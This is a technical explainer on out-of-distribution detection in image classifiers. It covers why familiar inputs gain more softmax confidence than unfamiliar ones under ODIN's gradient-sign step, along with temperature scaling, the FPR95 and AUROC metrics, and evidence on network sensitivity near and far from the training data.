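# Why familiar inputs respond more strongly than unfamiliar ones to confidence-raising perturbations

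## Familiar inputs, softmax confidence and the step that raises it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The largest probability serves as its confidence, and a tiny, calculated change to the pixels can raise it. Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, receives a new CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog and a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. Someone then changes both pictures by the same amount, each in the direction that makes the network more confident. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, found that pictures like the dog usually gain more confidence, and they used this difference to build ODIN, a detector of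 unfamiliar inputs. One would expect the house number to react more, because nothing in training fixed how the network should behave on such pictures.

Such detectors exist because the inputs a classifier receives in use don't always come from the same distribution as its training data. Classifiers are built on the assumption that they do, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. When an input comes from a different distribution, the classifier still spreads its probability over the classes it has, and the result can look confident. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch these inputs while still classifying the ordinary ones.

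### Familiar, near and far

A familiar input (researchers say "in-distribution") comes from the same distribution as the training data. It need not be a training example. CIFAR-10, for example, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The test images are familiar too, and experimenters usually measure on them. An unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") input comes from some other distribution, which in practice means a dataset showing other kinds of things, or random noise.

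Some unfamiliar inputs differ much more from the training data than others do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, sorts the test sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier into two groups. The near group consists of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, both of which show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The far group consists of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), texture patterns and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in subject and in low-level image statistics. The benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images because they overlap with CIFAR. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that Zhang and colleagues could not group the test sets for ImageNet classifiers by content. They grouped them by how well existing detectors did on each set, so "near" there means little more than "hard to detect".

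A common way to think about the difference is geometric. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Most points in such a space are meaningless noise, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) puts it, and only a small subset are valid images. The data manifold is the thin region around which the training data lie. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on MNIST pictures of the digit 1, which have 784 pixels. Six estimated that the pictures really vary along only about 8 to 13 dimensions, though one of the others returned 85.

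Images are only hypothesized to lie on or near such a region. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial but lists a good deal of evidence for it. Images may also not form a single manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces of different dimensions, and that an image's class label is a good guide to which piece it belongs to. The arguments about confidence mostly depend only on the looser idea that far inputs lie well off the region and near inputs may lie close to it.

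### Logits, temperature and the softmax score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Write f₁(x), …, f_N(x) for the logits of input x over N classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

The number T is the temperature. Training uses T = 1, but T can be changed afterwards without changing the network. The softmax score, written S(x; T) or just S, is the largest of the N probabilities. Most of what follows uses it to measure confidence.

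For three classes with logits 6, 2 and 1, the softmax score is 0.976 at T = 1, 0.439 at T = 10 and 0.3343 at T = 1000, where it is barely above the one third that equal logits would give. A high temperature flattens the probabilities without changing which class comes first. It also leaves the score more room to rise. At T = 1 the score is saturated, meaning that it is so close to 1 that no change to the logits can raise it by more than 0.024.

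A second summary of the same logits is the logit gap, the average amount by which the largest logit exceeds the others:

U₁(x) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{i ≠ ŷ} [f_ŷ(x) − f_i(x)]

where ŷ is the class with the largest logit. In the example the gap is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. Unlike the softmax score it has no ceiling. At very high temperatures the two nearly merge, since Liang and colleagues show that the softmax score then depends on the logits almost entirely through U₁.

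A softmax score is not a reliable probability of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average softmax score of 91%. Even so, a randomly chosen test digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten. Their baseline detector therefore accepts an input as familiar if its softmax score is high enough, without changing the input first.

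### The confidence-raising step

Liang and colleagues add a change to the input. To find it they compute the input gradient, the vector of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes. For a CIFAR-10 image and the output log S, that is 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value of each pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the slopes for training, delivers all of them in one backward pass. The confidence-raising step then keeps only the sign of each slope:

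x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Every input value moves by the same small amount ε, up where an increase raises the score and down where a decrease does. (Liang and colleagues write the formula with two minus signs, which cancel.) Using log S instead of S does not change the direction, because log S rises whenever S does, but it does change the size of the reported gain.

Suppose an input has only three values, with slopes 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε is 0.01. The step adds 0.01 to the first value, subtracts 0.01 from the second and adds 0.01 to the third. The contributions to log S are 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001, which sum to 0.008. No other change that keeps each value within 0.01 of where it started does better, so long as the slopes stay roughly constant over the step. For any number of values the rule is

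log S(x′; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute slopes. The approximation is good for small ε and fails for large ones. While it holds, asking which inputs gain more from the step in log S amounts to asking which inputs have the larger sum of absolute slopes.

The steps are small. For one CIFAR-10 network, Liang and colleagues used ε = 0.0014 on most test sets, and the published code for *ODIN* shows that this is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. One brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the step moves each colour value by roughly a third of a level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store.

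Such a small change can have a large effect because it is made to many inputs at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an earlier paper on fooling classifiers, considers a linear output with n inputs whose weights have average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε·m·n. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.0014, that is 4.3 times the average weight size, from a change too small to see. Random noise of the same size can have almost no effect, because its contributions are as likely to lower the output as to raise it, and on average they cancel.

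Goodfellow and colleagues designed the fast gradient sign method to make a network misclassify its inputs. The method adds ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)) to the input x, where θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the true label and J is the cost that training minimises. For a softmax classifier, that cost is normally minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so the step lowers that probability. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 (a different scale from ODIN's), a convolutional network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

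ODIN uses the sign of the gradient for the opposite purpose, to raise the network's confidence. This step needs no true label, because it pushes towards whichever class already has the largest logit; the ODIN code passes the network's own top class to the cost function as the "label". If the network has classified a dog correctly, the step at T = 1 is the exact reverse of the adversarial one. If it has mistaken the dog for a cat, the step makes it more confident in "cat". The adversarial step is undefined for the house number, because none of the ten classes is the true one, but the confidence-raising step works just as it does for the dog. Detection requires this, because one has to apply the step without knowing which kind of input has arrived.

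Sensitivity is how much a particular output changes under a particular perturbation, and the choice of either can reverse whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs count as more sensitive. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied changes to the network's parameters rather than to its inputs. They measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters in the direction of greatest curvature. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the value was about 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on near unfamiliar ones and 3,417 on far ones, so unfamiliar inputs were more sensitive by this measure. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Liang and colleagues, who changed the pixels and measured the softmax score.

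### What a detector does with the score

A detector of this kind computes one number per input and classifies the input as familiar if that number is at or above a threshold. Two measures of how well this works recur throughout the literature, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both among the usual ones.

In a hypothetical example, 18 of 20 familiar images have softmax scores between 0.90 and 0.94, one scores 0.70 and one scores 0.40. Of 10 unfamiliar images, two score 0.80, three score 0.60 and five score 0.30. To accept 95% of the familiar images, or 19 of the 20, the threshold has to drop to 0.70, so the two unfamiliar images at 0.80 are also accepted. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted, so a lower value is better. Here it is 2 in 10, or 20%.

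AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The example has 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images, which make 200 pairs. Eighteen familiar images score above all 10 unfamiliar ones, the one at 0.70 scores above 8, and the one at 0.40 scores above 5. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 180 + 8 + 5 = 193 of the 200 pairs, an AUROC of 96.5%.

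Papers differ in which group they count as "positive". Liang and colleagues use familiar inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use unfamiliar ones. The choice does not affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it does change FPR95. When unfamiliar inputs are the positive group, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) warns that published figures under the same name can therefore be different metrics.

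In the example, a perturbation that raises every score by the same amount changes neither measure, because both depend only on the scores relative to each other.

| Effect of the step on the scores | Threshold that keeps 19 of 20 | Unfamiliar images accepted | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 0.70 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 96.5% |
| Every image gains 0.05 | 0.75 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 96.5% |
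| Only the familiar image at 0.70 gains, rising to 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Only the unfamiliar images at 0.60 gain, rising to 0.75 | 0.70 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 95.0% |

FPR95 changes a lot here while AUROC barely changes, because FPR95 depends on the few familiar images with the lowest scores. No single image matters this much in a real test set of thousands, but a step that raises the lowest-scoring familiar images above the highest-scoring unfamiliar ones can still improve FPR95 a lot and AUROC only a little.

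ODIN applies its threshold to S(x′; T), the softmax score after the step, not to the gain. In *Learning ODIN*, Jevnisek and Avidan (2022) describe the rule as a threshold on the gain, S(x′) − S(x), which would be a different detector. Under ODIN's rule, an image with a high starting score and a small gain can outrank one with a low starting score and a large gain, so a good detection result reflects the starting scores as well as the response to the step.

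## Why unfamiliar inputs were expected to be more sensitive

Researchers have long expected neural networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the prevailing belief in machine learning. Some detectors depend on it: according to *GradPCA* (2025), a growing number of methods that use gradients assume that unfamiliar inputs "trigger distinct or unstable model responses". Applied to the confidence-raising step, the belief becomes an argument:

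1. Training makes the network's output stable around the training data.
2. Nothing in training constrains the output elsewhere.
3. So the output has steeper slopes off the data manifold than near it.
4. So a small step changes the network's confidence more on an unfamiliar input than on a familiar one.

Liang and colleagues usually found the opposite of the last statement, so either one of the first three is false or the last does not follow from them.

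The expectation may even have influenced descriptions of results that contradict it. The detector GradNorm scores an input by the size of a gradient with respect to the network's last-layer weights. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that familiar inputs produce more peaked predictions and therefore larger gradients. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) instead attributes GradNorm's larger gradients to unfamiliar inputs. Both descriptions concern the weight gradient, whereas the confidence-raising step depends on the gradient with respect to the input.

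### Stability around the training data

Ordinary training rewards correct outputs at the training points but does not directly penalise steep slopes there. Training on noisy copies of the inputs does penalise them, because a steep function gives different outputs for copies of the same image, which raises the loss. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) summarises the standard analysis, in which small Gaussian noise has the same average effect as a penalty on the squared gradient at each training point, provided the network fits those points. Many classifiers are trained without such noise, so researchers need to measure whether they end up flat at the training points.

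Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, did this with two measures. One uses the Jacobian of the class probabilities, a table whose entry J_ij is the rate at which the probability of class i changes as input value j changes. For MNIST, with ten digits and 784 pixels, it holds 7,840 slopes. The Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

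‖J(x)‖_F = √( Σ_i Σ_j J_ij(x)² )

The Frobenius norm ‖J(x)‖_F measures how strongly the probabilities respond to random noise. If every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise of small variance v, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about v · ‖J(x)‖_F². Terms that multiply the noise in two different pixels average to zero because the noise is independent across pixels.

The second measure counts linear regions. A ReLU unit, the most common building block of such networks, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the logits are a linear function of the pixels. The input space therefore splits into regions, each with its own linear function, and a path makes a transition when it crosses from one region into another. Unlike the Jacobian norm, which measures how steep the probabilities are, the density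 of transitions measures how often the slopes of the logits change.

Novak and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and averaged the results. The network had 20 layers of 200 units and was fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They then followed elliptical paths through the 784-dimensional input space. To draw an ellipse through three digits, they projected the digits onto a plane as the corners of an equilateral triangle, drew the circle through the corners and mapped it back into the input space.

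| Path | What lies on it | Sensitivity along it |
|---|---|---|
| Random ellipse | Almost certainly nothing like a digit | Uniform |
| Ellipse through three training digits of different classes | The three digits, with blends of unlike digits between them | Falls sharply near each digit |
| Ellipse through three training digits of one class | The three digits, with blends of like digits between them | Lower between the digits than on the mixed-class path |

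Both measures gave this pattern. In a separate 15-layer network, Novak and colleagues mapped the region boundaries of the last hidden layer on a flat slice through three training points, before and after training. After training, the points lay in areas with few boundaries.

This is good evidence for the first statement in small networks, but weaker evidence for the third than it seems. The low points on the paths were training examples, whereas a familiar input usually isn't in the training set. The high points were blends of digits, which are a special kind of unfamiliar input. A path from a 3 to an 8 has to cross a decision boundary, where the probability of "3" falls and that of "8" rises, so the probabilities must change steeply somewhere even if the network behaves normally off the manifold. Saturation of the softmax can also make the probability Jacobian small near training data. It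 can't explain the fall in transitions, which don't involve the softmax, but fewer transitions mean only that the slopes change less often near the data, and those slopes could still be large.

Fitting the training data does not by itself make a network insensitive to changes near that data. Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in whether their training labels were correct or random. Both networks in each pair fitted their training set perfectly, but the one trained on random labels was more sensitive.

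Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) provide evidence from larger networks in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They estimated the density of region boundaries near a point by counting how many units switch within a small neighbourhood of it. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this density first rose around the data, then fell late in training, long after the networks had fitted their training sets. It also fell around test images. In a small MNIST network, whose regions they could compute exactly on a slice of the input space, the boundaries had moved away from the data and gathered along the decision boundary. Patel and Montúfar (2024) relate this density to slope in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They prove that a closely related density, averaged over the data, gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies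 there.

Two results in Humayun and colleagues don't fit the simple picture. In the MNIST network, the density also fell around random points, so a drop near the data does not imply a rise everywhere else. Batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's activations that is standard in convolutional classifiers, weakened the effect. In an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) trained with it on ImageNet, the density around the data kept rising.

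A network can also be stable around an input that it confidently misclassifies. For networks that fitted their training sets perfectly, Novak and colleagues compared the Jacobian norm with the loss on individual test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. These were familiar images, but the network could be just as stable around an unfamiliar one, such as a house number that it confidently calls a truck.

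### What constrains the network elsewhere

The network uses the same weights for every input, so the weights that fit the training data also determine its output on inputs outside the training set. That output can be quite regular, even though the training loss contains no term for those inputs.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images or text and tested them on shifted versions, such as corrupted photographs or sketches. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model could do so, the closer the network's outputs came to the best constant prediction, which is the best one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, this prediction gives every class the same probability. They also found exceptions, among them adversarial inputs.

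This is evidence against the idea that outputs off the data are arbitrary, but not direct evidence against steep slopes, because outputs can stay close to a constant on average and still change sharply between nearby inputs. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports estimates of how steep CIFAR-10 networks are on real images and on sets of 50,000 images made of random pixels. The steepness on random pixels closely matched the steepness on the training data, but it should have been much greater if the third statement were a general rule. However, the networks were trained with 20% of their labels corrupted, and wrong labels make a network more sensitive around its training data, so cleanly trained networks might show a larger difference.

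### Inputs very far from the data

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, show that the slopes of a classifier's probabilities can vanish far from the data. Their result covers ReLU networks with a softmax output. Take an input x and multiply one of its coordinates, x_d, by a factor α that grows without limit. Then, for every class c,

‖∇ₓ p(c | x)‖₂ → 0 as α → ∞

where the double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the square root of the sum of squared slopes.

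The proof starts from the linear regions. There are finitely many, and each is convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. The moving input must therefore end up in a single region and stay there. In that region the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a fixed matrix of slopes with one row per class and one column per coordinate. As x_d grows, each logit heads for plus or minus infinity at a constant rate. One logit pulls ever further ahead of the others, and its class takes all the probability. The chain rule then gives the slopes of a class probability:

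∇ₓ p_c = Σ_k p_c · (1[c = k] − p_k) · v_k

Here v_k is row k of V, and 1[c = k] is 1 when c and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Once one probability is near 1 and the rest are near 0, the factor in front of each v_k is close to zero. These factors shrink exponentially while v_k stays fixed, so the sum goes to zero.

Suppose that in the final region the two logits of a two-class network are 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, and that x₂ is 0. At x₁ = 1 the logits differ by 2, and the first class's probability rises at a rate of 0.21 per unit of x₁. At x₁ = 5 the rate is about 0.00009, and at x₁ = 10 it is about 0.000000004. The probabilities flatten even though the difference between the logits keeps growing by 2 per unit of x₁.

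Ulmer and Cinà require that V contain no zeros, so that every logit responds to the growing coordinate. The result also requires that no two logits grow at the same rate in that coordinate. For example, if the logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, V has no zeros, but the logits differ by 2x₂ however large x₁ becomes, so the probabilities stay sensitive to x₂. Ulmer and Cinà impose this condition only in a second proposition, where they show that the softmax score tends to 1. The starting value of x_d must also be nonzero, because scaling zero leaves it at zero. Under these conditions, the confidence-raising step gains less and less as the input moves away, because S is already close to its maximum.

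On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas where the gradient almost vanished, but also strips of large gradient that followed the decision boundaries far beyond the data. An input that moves parallel to an axis eventually leaves such a strip, unless the boundary is also parallel to that axis. In that case, the two leading logits grow at the same rate, a tie that the proof has to exclude.

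All of this is consistent with the ellipse experiment. Novak and colleagues scaled their random ellipses so that the points on them had about the same length as training digits, whereas Ulmer and Cinà let one coordinate go to infinity. Pixel values have a fixed range, so images of house numbers are a finite distance from CIFAR-10, and the limit gives no estimate of the slope at a real unfamiliar image. But it rules out a general law that the probabilities get steeper with distance from the data. In both the toy experiment and the slices that Humayun and colleagues drew, the steepest places lay along decision boundaries. The slope at an unfamiliar image therefore depends a good deal on where the image falls relative to those boundaries. Confidence can differ too, since Kang and colleagues saw it fall on shifted datasets, while it rises to certainty in Ulmer and Cinà's limit.

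Recent work on larger networks gives the expectation some indirect support. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that slightly changing selected pixels of an image shifts the strongest internal activations of a ResNet-50 more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. *DUO* (2026) uses the response of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to small changes in random directions as one of its signals of unfamiliarity. Neither paper measures how steeply a classifier's confidence changes with the pixels.

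### From random noise to a chosen direction

The fourth statement would not follow even if the network were steeper at unfamiliar inputs in the sense of Novak and colleagues. Their Jacobian norm describes the average response to random noise, whereas the confidence-raising step is a highly specific perturbation. They explicitly contrast their measure with work on adversarial examples, which concerns highly specific perturbations.

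Write g for the gradient of log S at some input. Independent noise with standard deviation ε in every input value changes log S by a typical amount of ε · ‖g‖₂. The confidence-raising step, as before, raises it by about ε · ‖g‖₁. These two sizes can rank inputs differently, as an example with four input values shows:

| Slopes | Typical change from noise | Gain from the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | ε | ε |
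| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | ε | 2ε |
| 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |

The input in the last row is the most sensitive to noise, but it gains less from the step than the input in the middle row. An input gains more from the step when its slopes are spread over many pixels, because the pixels' contributions add up instead of cancelling as they do under noise. With n input values, ‖g‖₁ can be anywhere from 1 to √n times ‖g‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so two images that respond equally to noise could differ 55-fold in their response to the step. Familiar images could therefore gain more just because their slopes are more evenly spread.

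Whether they are is a separate empirical question. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) similarly claims that, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gradient of the largest logit is concentrated in fewer coordinates for unfamiliar images. It compares 1,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. But these coordinates are the features that feed the last layer, not pixels. In a standard ResNet-50 that layer is linear, so the gradient is the row of weights for the predicted class, and the two groups can differ only because the network predicts different classes for them. The claim is therefore weak evidence about how slopes are spread over pixels.

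The gap between the effects of average and chosen input changes can also widen with depth. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks, with weights chosen for the purpose rather than learned, in which the distance between a chosen pair of nearby inputs grows exponentially with the number of layers. Pairs that differ by random Gaussian noise show no such growth in the same networks, even at the 95th percentile. The direction of the change also matters. For instance, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that unfamiliar inputs lose more confidence under perturbation than familiar ones.

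The argument also conflates two meanings of "off the manifold", which can describe either an input that lies off the manifold or a change that moves an input off it. To measure the effect of such changes on CIFAR-10 images, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate which directions run along the manifold at each image. They then added random noise of a fixed size either along those directions or at right angles to them. Ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classifiers reacted more to the noise that led off the manifold. Training for robustness reduced this reaction first, until the classifiers reacted more to noise along the manifold.

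*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) found a different tendency inside a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where training aligned the slopes with the directions in which the data's activations vary. That result concerns internal activations, whereas Srinivas and colleagues perturbed the pixels, as the confidence-raising step does. In pixel space, an ordinary classifier can have steep slopes even at a familiar image, in the directions that training left unconstrained. The step can use those slopes, so a lack of constraint off the manifold is no reason to expect a larger gain for the unfamiliar image.

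## The finding that familiar inputs gain more confidence

Liang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier's slopes at familiar and unfamiliar images and found that the slopes were usually larger at the familiar ones. They posted the paper in 2017 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. Their detector, ODIN, was meant to improve on the baseline detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel by using a high temperature and adding the confidence-raising step. They measured the slopes to explain why that step helps.

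### Networks, datasets and settings

Liang and colleagues trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on CIFAR-100. DenseNet-BC-100 has 100 layers, arranged in blocks in which every layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers. The other two are Wide ResNets with 28 and 40 layers. The DenseNet misclassified 4.8% of the test images on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on CIFAR-100, and the 28-layer Wide ResNet did slightly better on both.

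The test images of the training dataset served as familiar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs came from seven sets:

- Tiny ImageNet, once with a 32-by-32 patch cropped from each picture ("crop") and once with the whole picture shrunk to that size ("resize")
- LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, in the same two versions
- iSUN, another collection of scenes, shrunk
- two sets of random noise, one Gaussian and one uniform

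A cropped patch shows only a local detail, so it resembles a CIFAR picture less than a shrunken photograph does. The cropped sets were about four times as far from CIFAR-100 as the shrunken ones, according to a statistical measure of the distance between datasets.

ODIN needs a temperature T and a step size ε. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) and 21 evenly spaced step sizes from 0 to 0.004. For each unfamiliar set, they held out 1,000 images, picked the settings with the lowest FPR95 on those images and tested on the rest. Tuning on the same kind of unfamiliar image used in the test gives ODIN an advantage that a detector in use would not have. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the advantage was small, since six of the seven tuning sets led to the same results.

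After ODIN accepts an image, the network classifies the original version, so the perturbation doesn't reduce its accuracy on accepted images. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which introduced GradNorm, says that the gradient affects the decision to accept or reject an image only "implicitly", through the altered input.

ODIN lowered FPR95 for all 28 combinations of network and unfamiliar set in the main comparison. The best-known result is for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against Tiny ImageNet (crop), where FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, FPR95 on the same unfamiliar set fell from 67.8% to 17.3%. The 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 improved less, with FPR95 falling from 38.9% to 23.4% and AUROC rising from 92.9% to 94.2%.

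### From slopes to gain

The rule that the step raises log S by about ε · ‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of log S, comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. For any small change δ to the input,

log S(x + δ; T) = log S(x; T) + Σ_i g_i δ_i + o(‖δ‖)

where the last term is an error that shrinks faster than the change itself. The confidence-raising step sets δ_i = ε · sign(g_i), so each product g_i δ_i becomes ε|g_i|, and the products add up to ε · ‖g‖₁.

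The 1-norm appears because the step limits the change in each input value separately, so every value can move the full ε regardless of the others. If the limit applied instead to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best change of length r would point along g, δ = r · g/‖g‖₂, and the gain would be r · ‖g‖₂.

Undoing the logarithm gives S(x′) ≈ S(x) · exp(ε‖g‖₁). In an invented example, a familiar and an unfamiliar image both start at a score of 0.900 and have gradient norms of 50 and 20, respectively. A step with ε = 0.0014 raises the familiar image to about 0.965 and the unfamiliar one to about 0.926. A threshold of 0.95 now separates them, which no threshold could do while their scores were equal. Liang and colleagues illustrate ODIN with a sketch of this situation.

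All these changes are much smaller at the high temperatures ODIN usually uses, but detection depends only on the order of the scores.

### Two observations about the gradient

Liang and colleagues report two separate facts about ‖g‖₁, both for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

1. At T = 1000, CIFAR-10 images tend to have larger gradient norms than images from most of the unfamiliar sets.
2. Among images with the same softmax score, the familiar ones have larger gradient norms on average. This holds at T = 1000 and also at T = 1.

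The first observation compares whole groups, so it could be a side effect of the starting scores. Familiar images tend to have higher scores, and if the gradient norm rose with the score, they would have larger norms for that reason alone. The second observation is the stronger claim because it holds the starting score fixed, so the score can't explain why the familiar images are more responsive.

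This finding is also the one that matters for detection. Suppose the norm depended only on the score, so that ‖g‖₁ = h(S) for some function h. The step would then change log S to log S + ε · h(S). Images with equal scores would still have equal scores afterwards, and with a small enough ε, higher-scoring images would stay ahead of lower-scoring ones. The order would not change, so neither FPR95 nor AUROC would. A small step can therefore improve detection only if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar images that started with equal or nearly equal scores.

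Still, the second observation doesn't imply the first. In this invented example at T = 1, gradient norms are small at high scores because of saturation:

| Starting score | Share of familiar images | Their gradient norm | Share of unfamiliar images | Their gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.70 | 10% | 30 | 50% | 20 |
| Average over the group | | 4.8 | | 10.5 |

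Familiar images have the larger norm at both scores, but their average norm is less than half that of unfamiliar images because most familiar images are in the saturated row. Liang and colleagues state that familiar images have the larger norm only for T = 1000, where saturation has no effect. Their finding that familiar inputs gain more therefore applies to typical inputs at a high temperature, and to inputs with matched scores at either temperature.

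Liang and colleagues show both observations as plots and give no numbers for the size of the difference. The second observation compares averages at each score, so many individual unfamiliar images may still respond more than familiar ones with the same score. The slopes were measured at the unaltered image, and they determine the gain only while ε is small. Liang and colleagues found that very large steps made detection worse, and suggest that the neglected terms of the expansion are the cause.

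They also point out that the result fits earlier work on adversarial examples. After that work, large slopes at familiar images were unsurprising, but the comparison with unfamiliar images was new.

### What temperature and the step each contribute

The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% combines the effects of both changes, but only the step perturbs the input. Liang and colleagues also plotted each change separately. Raising the temperature alone improved detection, but the benefit levelled off above about T = 100. They also proved that, without a step, the detection error approaches a fixed limit as T grows, so raising the temperature further can't substitute for the step. The step alone also improved detection if ε was well chosen.

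Numbers for the temperature alone can be worked out from their check on tuning sets. When they tuned on LSUN (crop), where the best ε was zero, the search chose T = 1000 and no step. Applying those settings to the other unfamiliar sets gives the middle column here (FPR95, networks trained on CIFAR-10):

| Network and unfamiliar set | T = 1, no step | T = 1000, no step | T = 1000 with step |
|---|---|---|---|
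| DenseNet, Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet, Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| DenseNet, iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Wide ResNet (28 layers), Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 38.9% | 27.1% | 23.4% |
| Wide ResNet (28 layers), Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 45.6% | 32.9% | 25.5% |
| Wide ResNet (28 layers), iSUN | 40.6% | 28.9% | 21.3% |

In the headline case, temperature accounts for 28.1 of the 30.4 percentage points and the step for the other 2.3. The step looks more effective when measured against the errors that remain after temperature scaling. It removes about a third of them in the first row, half in the next two, and between a seventh and a quarter for the Wide ResNet.

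This split counts everything temperature can achieve alone as temperature's share, and only what the step adds to that as the step's share. If their effects partly overlap, counting the step first would make its share larger. The search also favours the step, because it could set ε to zero whenever no step helped. So the last two columns are evidence that familiar images respond more on these sets, but they support a much smaller effect than the headline suggests.

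### The same kind of step on a distance score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, soon applied a step of this kind to a different score. They work with the features φ(x), the outputs of the layer just before the logits. For each class c, they compute the average feature vector μ_c of its training images, along with one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

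M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Unlike ordinary distance, the Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which the training features vary little. A high M means that the image lies close to some class. The step is ODIN's with M in place of log S:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

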